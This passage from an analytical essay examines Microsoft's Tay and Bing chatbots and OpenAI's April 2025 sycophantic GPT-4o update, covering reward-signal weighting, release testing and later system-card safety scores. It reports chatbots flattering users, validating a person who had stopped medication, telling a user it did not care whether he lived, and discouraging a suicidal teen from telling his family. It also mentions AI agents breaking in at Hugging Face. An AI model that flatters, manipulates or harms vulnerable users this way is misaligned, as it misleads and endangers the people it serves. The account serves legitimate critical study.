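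Neither Tay nor Sydney seems to have changed Microsoft's belief that AI has to be tested in the real world. Lee reaffirmed it in 2016, and Microsoft repeated it almost word for word about Bing. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Mehdi told Axios in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark as an example of what is wrong with the industry. The first-week post and Scott both made the same point. In May, when Microsoft opened the preview to everyone, it called real-world testing "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023).

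From Tay, Microsoft had learned to expect attackers, restrict what a bot could broadcast, and react quickly. It had not learned the broader lesson, and still used the public to find out how its chatbot behaved in long conversations. By Nye's definition this is simple learning, or tactical adaptation. Testing on the public may also have been a reasonable choice. Bing's worst conversations upset a few people and seem to have caused no lasting harm, so a Microsoft executive could argue that the test did little damage and taught the company a lot. That argument gets weaker as models get stronger, because it depends on even the worst surprise being minor.

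### What it cost, what lasted and who got the blame

An outsider can learn very little about Microsoft's priorities from its withdrawal of Tay, because the company gave up so little. Fortune had described bots like Tay as research projects that might never become products. Bing gave Microsoft a far better opportunity to show its priorities by making a sacrifice, but the company kept the service running throughout. Even the five-turn cap was a small sacrifice by Microsoft's own figures. Its post announcing the cap, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Pausing the chatbot for three months would have been a large sacrifice, because Google was about to release a rival.

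Microsoft's formal bodies have lasted much longer than its caps did. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has a chapter on how the company decides to release generative AI. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, Microsoft says teams must notify the Office of Responsible AI of "sensitive uses", such as those that could affect people's physical safety or human rights, and then take extra steps. This procedure is real and outlasted both scandals, but it works best when a team can tell in advance that a use is sensitive, and the people who built Bing thought they were building a search engine.

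Microsoft weakened other safeguards. In March 2023, a month after Sydney, it laid off what remained of the ethics and society team that Montgomery had addressed. The layoffs were part of a much larger round announced in January, before Bing's launch, so they were not a reaction to Sydney. But they suggest that Sydney hadn't convinced any of Microsoft's leaders that the company had too few people to raise objections.

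Lee's 2016 post remains the most candid account Microsoft has published of what went wrong with either bot. He blamed attackers but also admitted an oversight by his own team. In its Bing posts, Microsoft gave a better technical explanation but admitted less. It described how long conversations confused the model without saying why nobody had checked for this, and it presented the discovery as a benefit of testing in public. A year later, in February 2024, the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, told a user who said he had post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether he lived or died. Microsoft returned to the explanation it had first given for Tay, saying that the behaviour was limited to a small number of prompts that people had crafted to get past its safety systems.

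In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, argued that companies should not build AI that seems to be conscious. A chatbot that declares its love and says it wants to be free is a fair example of such AI. His argument is closer to a new belief, but Suleyman joined Microsoft only in 2024, after running his own chatbot company. If his view now guides the product, Microsoft learned in the way Simon described, by hiring someone who already held that view.

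Microsoft's statements in 2026 respond to a different danger. *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in September that the company had drafted a code of conduct requiring its AI systems never to resist correction or shutdown and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. The newspaper placed the draft in the context of AI leaders' fear of losing control of their systems and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face that July. Ghosh (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Urges 'Emergency Brake' For AI Research*, reports that Smith called in October for an "emergency brake" for AI and for independent assessments, and complained that AI faces fewer mandatory safeguards than milk. An outside assessor with the power to delay a launch would have been a serious obstacle to Bing in February 2023. Smith was asking governments to impose that obstacle on every company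 at once, which is much easier for Microsoft than accepting it alone.

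## What did OpenAI conclude from the sycophantic update of April 2025?

OpenAI explained its failure far more fully than Microsoft had explained Tay or Bing. After the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, the chatbot began to endorse almost anything people proposed. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. OpenAI withdrew the update and then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the second, it described how it trains ChatGPT, who had doubts before the launch, and why it went ahead anyway.

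### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Altman announced on X that the company had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but users soon complained. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) cites a Reddit user who said ChatGPT had described his plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and told him to put $30,000 into it. Other cases were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) repeats a report that a user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and that ChatGPT replied it was proud of them for speaking so clearly.

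OpenAI's staff watched early use of the update for two days and decided by Sunday, 27 April, that the model wasn't behaving as they had expected. Late that night, they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid new faults.

But the version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the new version HH and the restored one, from late March, GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and the company didn't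 want to lose those gains.

### The two explanations

OpenAI published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of training. Anyone who read only this account could have concluded that the flattery had surprised the whole company.

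On 2 May OpenAI admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its decision-makers had considered these doubts and launched the update anyway, which OpenAI now called "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI also disclosed that the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a new way, and admitted that it had told users too little in its release notes.

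Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, found the first post thin but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI named its own mistaken assumptions, and few developers do as well on the test of stated cause. But it did not say who had approved the launch, as Georgetown Law pointed out. It also said only that people who tried the update in advance had liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those people were also more likely to return to ChatGPT every day, a result with obvious commercial value.

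### How approval can reward flattery

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored well. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

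The numbers in the following example are invented. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Score on main signal | Score on user feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

frank = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w

flattering = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

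The flattering answer scores higher when 0.5w > 0.2(1 − w), that is, when the weight w is above 2/7, or about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66. At 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.64. The main signal gives the frank answer a higher score at either weight, but above 2/7 it no longer determines which answer scores higher overall.

OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them, and it wrote that each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself. The same example shows how two changes can seem harmless when tested separately but favor flattery when combined. Suppose a second change makes the main signal slightly worse at detecting flattery, so that it scores the flattering answer 0.7 instead of 0.6. With that change alone, and no user feedback, the frank answer still leads by 0.8 to 0.7. With user feedback at a weight of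 0.2 and the original main signal, the frank answer leads by 0.72 to 0.66. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.74 to 0.72.

Even a small lead can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of this training, in which the probability of a response after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(βr)

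where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose the model flattered in one case in ten before training, and the flattering answer leads by 0.08, as it does above when w is 0.4. If β is 20, the model will flatter about 35 per cent of the time, and if β is 50, about 86 per cent.

Shapira and colleagues also checked how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. For questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several responses, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

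Engineers at Meta found a similar problem in the social chatbots they build for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, but often don't when the chatbot asks a useful clarifying question. A model trained to predict thumbs-up ratings therefore learns to reward flattery and pleasantries over useful questions. The engineers concluded that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose training examples.

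OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and people don't prefer flattery in every setting. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between two chatbot responses. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

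Chatbot Arena, the set with the 8.6-point gap, is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings because its users vote on responses to their own prompts. Its gap rose to 23.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. If he is right, thumbs ratings are an especially risky kind of feedback.

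### Why the review did not stop the launch

OpenAI put each update through several checks. Offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, measured personality and skills such as maths and coding. Expert testers talked to the model and judged how it felt to use. Safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help malicious users. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small group of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

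The update did well in offline evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI's process did not include a test for sycophancy, so the only evidence against the update was testers' impressions, and the company decided to trust the favourable results instead.

Lambert sympathises with that decision. He points out that AI companies often produce models that seem slightly odd in ways that are hard to identify, and that researchers learn to trust measurements over hunches. But an A/B test is a poor way to find rare harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one user in a thousand gets dangerous encouragement, which would be half a million of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Even if all of them pressed thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and many would press thumbs-up because they wanted the encouragement.

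The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI needed a test that could provide evidence if the testers had only a vague feeling, but if they had already identified sycophancy, it mainly needed to listen to them, and a new test would have fixed only part of the problem.

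Georgetown Law also points to OpenAI's earlier cuts to safety work. In April the Financial Times reported that the company had greatly reduced the time and resources it spent on safety testing. Ten days before it finished releasing the update, OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from the risks its Preparedness Framework required it to check before a release. These moves suggest that OpenAI was in a hurry, but they don't explain why it didn't test for sycophancy, because its release process had never included such a test.

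### What researchers already knew

Researchers had known about sycophancy for years before April 2025. One described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers showed that models trained on human preferences often favoured a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a more accurate one. Public test sets were also available. OpenAI therefore had little excuse for being surprised that users might reward flattery, and its lack of a test for sycophancy is even harder to excuse because its own Model Spec prohibited the behaviour.

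A test might not have been enough, though. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that the company should have had one, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* he also asked what the tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. Agreement is often appropriate, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' work suggests that a test therefore has to judge whether the user is right before it can tell flattery from appropriate agreement.

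### The promises

OpenAI made promises in both posts. The table sorts them into the four grades of response by what each promise would change if OpenAI kept it.

| Promise | Grade |
|---|---|
| **29 April** | |
| Give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback | Process change |
| Adjust training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy | Product fix |
| Add guardrails for honesty and transparency | Product fix |
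| Let users choose among personalities and adjust ChatGPT's behaviour | Product fix |
| Let more users test models before release | Process change |
| Expand evaluations to find problems other than sycophancy | Process change |
| Explore "democratic" feedback on default behaviour | Publicity management, unless something comes of it |
| **2 May** | |
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Process change |
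| Approve behaviour at each launch, and block launches over it even when A/B tests look good | Process change, or revised priorities if OpenAI uses it |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test for some updates | Process change |
| Give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight | Process change |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Process change |
| Check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec | Process change |
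| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Publicity management |
| Make personal advice a more meaningful part of safety work | Too vague to place |

Announcing known limitations gets the lowest grade only because it changes what the company tells the public. It is more useful than an apology because people can act on the information.

OpenAI promised more personalisation, which is an odd remedy for a chatbot that pleases people too much. Letting users choose a personality might give some of them franker answers, but those who enjoy flattery can choose a flattering one. Giving a model personal information can also make it more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. These profiles differ from the feature OpenAI promised, but they resemble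 ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI admitted had worsened sycophancy in some cases.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour. Until then, the tests that could stop a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, the same risk Microsoft had mainly prepared for with Bing. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used the results more to track its progress than to hold back releases.

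OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It had faced almost exactly this choice in April and got it wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, acknowledged in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* that the commitment gave testers a form of veto, and was stunned that such concerns could not already stop a launch. He wanted testers to be able to stop any launch until somebody persuaded them otherwise. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether an impression was serious enough, so the executives who had overruled the testers in April might still be able to do so.

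Keeping the promise would also delay good updates. Suppose testers feel uneasy about four updates in every ten, and only one of the four has a serious fault. A company that blocked all four would catch the bad one but delay three good ones that users already liked. Managers would soon be tempted to ask for firmer evidence than a feeling, which is how OpenAI came to ignore the testers in the first place. A developer that accepted those delays would have changed its priorities.

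### "This wasn't a primary focus"

OpenAI wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It said it had seen less of this even a year earlier, and that "this wasn't a primary focus" at the time. The lesson concerns how much harm a failure could do. A flattering chatbot is an irritation to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can seriously harm someone deciding whether to take medicine or leave a marriage. Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

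Some people at OpenAI had seen the danger years earlier. In 2020 its safety and policy staff looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to give people chatbot friends, and found that some users had come to depend on them. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

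OpenAI also had newer evidence, published in March 2025, the month before the update. In late 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study couldn't show that ChatGPT caused this, since lonely people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers considered reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea stalled for months.

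So OpenAI's statement about its focus is probably accurate, but it makes the discovery sound newer than it was. In Simon's terms, some people inside the company had the knowledge, but those who approved launches either lacked it or gave it little weight. The April failure may have moved that knowledge up to people who could act on it, which counts as organisational learning even though the facts were old.

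### Had OpenAI changed its mind about approval?

Before the launch, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval in an A/B test than to its own experts' doubts when judging whether the update was good for users. Afterwards it wrote that feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, that the company is responsible for interpreting feedback correctly, and that its staff should be critical of metrics that conflict with hands-on testing. If OpenAI believed this, it changed its view of what approval measures, and it would have reason to distrust approval as evidence that any of its products is good for users, even where flattery is not the problem.

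But OpenAI could have written the same post even if it had only added a missing test and kept trying to please users. Mowshowitz noticed that it never promised to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. It called the signal "often useful", and in its first post it proposed to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better target than a thumbs-up after one answer, but the aim is still to satisfy the user. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's main takeaway was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. Heavy users in OpenAI's own study had returned most of all, but later that year its spokesperson told the two reporters that the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

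The rollback fits either explanation, since OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update. The return to GG is more revealing because OpenAI had to choose between less flattery and better performance, and chose performance. In its defence, OpenAI needed a stable replacement within hours, and an older model would have been worse at much of what people use ChatGPT for.

Even a promise to give up the thumbs signal would not have shown whether OpenAI had changed its beliefs about risk or only its tactics. Nie and colleagues did not use thumbs-up predictions as a direct reward, but their stated goal was to increase engagement. They had found that the signal was a bad way to do that, which is simple learning in Nye's sense.

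Observers also disagree about whether the pursuit of engagement contributed to the failure. Lambert blames errors in training and evaluation, and reports that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories aren't thinking about user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team. Both could be right, because the engineers may have been trying to make ChatGPT more helpful while the managers who compared the candidate versions saw that HH brought people back.

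OpenAI revised its belief about how well its own checks work. It had learned that a model could do well in offline evaluations and be popular with users while being bad for some of them, and it admitted this in more detail than Lee had after Tay. It seems also to have raised its estimate of how much harm flattery can do. By May 2025 it had changed its process and promised to change its priorities, but it had not yet shown that it would give up more speed or popularity to avoid that harm. It would not have to do so until users next liked a model that worried its testers.

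## Did OpenAI keep its promises when they became costly?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to test its models for sycophancy before releasing them, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when users liked the model. It kept the first promise with its next big release, that August. The second was harder to keep, and between November 2025 and August 2026 OpenAI released at least four ChatGPT models that had scored worse than their predecessors on one or more of its own tests of how a model treats vulnerable people.

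### What OpenAI knew by the summer of 2025

The first warnings came in March, before the April update, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar". But the company did not see how common such conversations were. Its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

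The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases that journalists collect can't show how often this happens, or whether the chatbot caused any particular crisis. After August, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would presumably have been ill without a chatbot.

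Altman wrote that there could be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people are prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI counted people who already showed signs of illness, while the professionals were thinking of everyone whom a constantly agreeable chatbot might push towards illness. A developer that worried only about the smaller group would test its model on people in obvious crisis and could miss the conversations that lead to a crisis.

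### The sycophancy scores

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model before release, reports the results of a sycophancy test. OpenAI's engineers took conversations like those people have with ChatGPT, scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to train GPT-5 not to flatter. This training has a larger effect than the change they had made to GPT-4o's system prompt in April.

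On a fixed set of messages that might elicit flattery, GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052 and its slower reasoning model scored 0.040. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic responses 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the version of GPT-4o then in service, so GPT-5 did more than undo the April update.

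OpenAI devised the score itself and trained the model on it, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Suppose the scorer detects open praise but misses responses that leave out the flaws in a user's plan. Training would remove the praise and leave the omissions, and a test using the same scorer would show a large improvement. OpenAI didn't say whether it used the same scorer for training and testing.

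Outsiders also found GPT-5 safer, though they studied its responses to people in distress, not its flattery. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. The MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

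OpenAI's later system cards for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.5 Instant and the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it, since it promised to add a sycophancy test to its release process but didn't promise to publish the results. But outsiders can't use these cards to check whether its newer models flatter people more than GPT-5 did.

The cards do cover a related danger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced one test for emotional reliance on ChatGPT and another for its responses to people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October, and it said the update led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*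 reports that OpenAI also trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to it, and that clinicians helped define what counts as unhealthy.

On the new tests, the share of acceptable responses rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for mental health, compared with the model ChatGPT used in mid-August. The older model was bound to score low because OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, but it still gave an unacceptable response in nearly three-quarters of the mental health cases. OpenAI had made GPT-5 much less sycophantic by its own measure, but released it before it had a test that could detect these failures.

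### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed all the older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI models, describes a swift backlash from users who had found GPT-4o personable and human and thought GPT-5 was stiff and robotic. Some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

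The removal isn't good evidence that OpenAI feared GPT-4o in particular, because it removed the other old models too. GPT-5 was designed to automatically send each question to the fast model or the slow one, and a shorter list of models suited that design.

OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers is more revealing. The company had just published figures in which GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. If OpenAI had thought the model was dangerous for people deeply attached to it, limiting it to subscribers would have been a strange precaution. Those people are probably more willing than most to pay for it, and a subscription doesn't protect them from flattery. In the company's defence, suddenly taking away a chatbot that someone depends on can also cause distress, and most users, who had no subscription, no longer had access to GPT-4o. But those are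 reasons for a short transition, and OpenAI kept the model for another six months.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when by its own account only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It would have lost angry subscribers if it had retired the model in August 2025. By February it had few such subscribers to lose, so the retirement is weak evidence of a change in priorities.

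Meanwhile, OpenAI had started giving users of its newer models some of what they missed. Altman announced in mid-October 2025 that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT more of a friend again. Users could choose a personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' well-being, which suggests it had decided to allow the feature before it had an answer.

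That same month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

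### Four launches with worse scores

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 a few weeks later, on 12 November, and described the fast version, GPT-5.1 Instant, as more conversational. By then it had made the mental health and emotional reliance tests a standard part of its safety review. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on both tests than the October model. Early trials with users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model anyway, said it was investigating, and noted that the new model still did better than the one from mid-August.

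The table shows one decline from each of the next three launches. The scores are the share of acceptable responses, so higher is better.

| Model and release date | Test on which it did worse | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm, standard test | 0.923 | 0.895 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, long conversations | 0.995 | 0.963 |
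| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm, long conversations | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI added the tests of long conversations shortly before it released GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) explains that a simulated user talks to the model and adapts to its replies, which can reveal problems that a single question would miss. Vasan had found this weakness in GPT-5, and Microsoft had seen a similar one when Bing's chatbot went wrong in long sessions.

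GPT-5.3 Instant was also meant to please users who disliked GPT-5's caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) promised fewer caveats and "dead ends", credited user feedback for the changes, and noted that problems of tone don't always show up in benchmarks. OpenAI had learned this from the April update, but now it used the lesson to make the chatbot more agreeable to use. Removing a pointless caveat is an improvement, but the model was also worse than its predecessor at handling medical emergencies, especially at judging when to ask for more information before referring someone for help.

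In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the share of unacceptable messages on the emotional reliance test had risen roughly sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent. OpenAI said that the change was not statistically significant, but a small test can easily miss a real change of this size. Suppose, for example, that each model had written 200 separate messages and the number of bad ones had risen from one to seven. If two equally safe models produced eight bad messages between them, the split would be at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time, so the result would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. OpenAI had promised in 2025 to block launches over behaviour that it could not measure precisely. That promise means much less if OpenAI waits for statistical significance before blocking a launch.

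The August launch is the hardest to reconcile with the promise. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for the company's main paying users, did significantly worse on self-harm than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The share of unacceptable messages tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI launched the model despite this decline, while bereaved families were suing the company over self-harm.

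OpenAI's defence, as in March and May, was that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on real users. In these trials it looked for bad responses, whereas the A/B tests that misled it in April 2025 measured whether people liked the model. But as OpenAI had written about GPT-5.1, such responses are so rare and the trials so small that the results are very uncertain. If one response in 100,000 is dangerous and a new model doubles the rate, a trial with 200,000 responses from each model would on average turn up two from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily hide.

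OpenAI promised in its March 2026 system card to investigate why the two kinds of test give different results. It repeated the promise in that year's other two system cards, in May and in August, when it released a model with a larger decline.

There is still a good case for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so ordinary conversations would go wrong far less often. The model did better on self-harm than the versions OpenAI had been using until June. It also made roughly 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, including on difficult medical questions, so a delay would have left people with worse medical information. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in April 2025, when it kept a sycophantic version of GPT-4o because that version was better at maths and science.

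Outsiders also can't count the launches that OpenAI blocked, because it publishes a system card only when it releases a model. It may have rejected several worse versions of GPT-5.6 before August. They can't easily compare scores over time either, because OpenAI warns that it keeps changing its tests and how it grades them. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 for self-harm in long conversations when it was released, 0.924 in the May card and 0.816 in the August card. Writing about GPT-5.1, Willison complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its tests contain.

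The following month, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The decline in August was therefore either temporary or something OpenAI knew how to fix, so a delay might have been short.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the other suits

Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. He died that April. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot periodically suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him information about a method. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death on 26 August.

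In its formal answer, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death. It blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. After the suit was filed, but before that answer, the company had publicly conceded that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That concession makes the count less reassuring, because safeguards that have worked many times can still fail at a critical moment.

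In November 2025, seven more suits followed in California. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three, people claimed that ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or worsened a mental health crisis. Including the Raines' case, OpenAI then faced five wrongful death suits. The complaints and OpenAI's answer are the parties' arguments, not court findings. A court would have to decide what ChatGPT wrote and whether it caused the deaths. Causation is difficult to establish when the person was already at risk.

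Even if OpenAI wins all the lawsuits, they gave the company a reason to be careful, whether or not anyone there had come to see ChatGPT as more dangerous.

### Did the lawsuits produce the safety measures?

Some of OpenAI's measures came before the Raines sued. By early May it had withdrawn the April update and promised to test for sycophancy. In June Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on protecting vulnerable users, and some responded with stories about their own relatives and friends. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic before releasing it on 7 August. In the system card published that day, it said it was consulting clinicians about emotional dependence and developing ways to measure it. That work, under way almost three weeks before the suit, led to the October tests.

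The measures for teenagers fit the legal explanation much better. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and several other companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Later that month OpenAI introduced parental controls, which could alert parents if their child appeared to be planning self-harm. The company said it would verify ages from December and give teenagers a more restricted model. By May 2026 it was applying extra protections to users it believed were under 18, and in August it published its first safety scores for that age group.

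OpenAI had known for years that chatbots could create dependence, and teenagers had used its products throughout. It introduced most of its protections for them within a year of being sued over a teenager's death. The timing alone doesn't establish whether the suit frightened the company's lawyers or made its executives understand something they had overlooked, since either would have led to parental controls.

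Even the measures OpenAI took before August may have had a legal motive, because its leaders had been reading strange emails from users since March and could have foreseen a lawsuit. But fear of the courts can't explain everything OpenAI did. In August 2026 it released a model and published figures showing that the model had become worse on self-harm. A company that cared only about its legal position would hardly have done this, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use the figures against it.

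### OpenAI's record on the six tests

OpenAI does best on transfer, or applying what it learned to other risks. A failure that began with absurd praise for bad business ideas led it to examine emotional reliance, delusions and self-harm, and then to extend the work to long conversations and teenagers. An executive who saw the April update only as an embarrassment about tone would have had little reason to go so far. OpenAI used the mental health and emotional reliance tests from October 2025 until at least September 2026, and made them harder during that time. It did not keep up its public reporting of the sycophancy score as well, although it had promised that score first.

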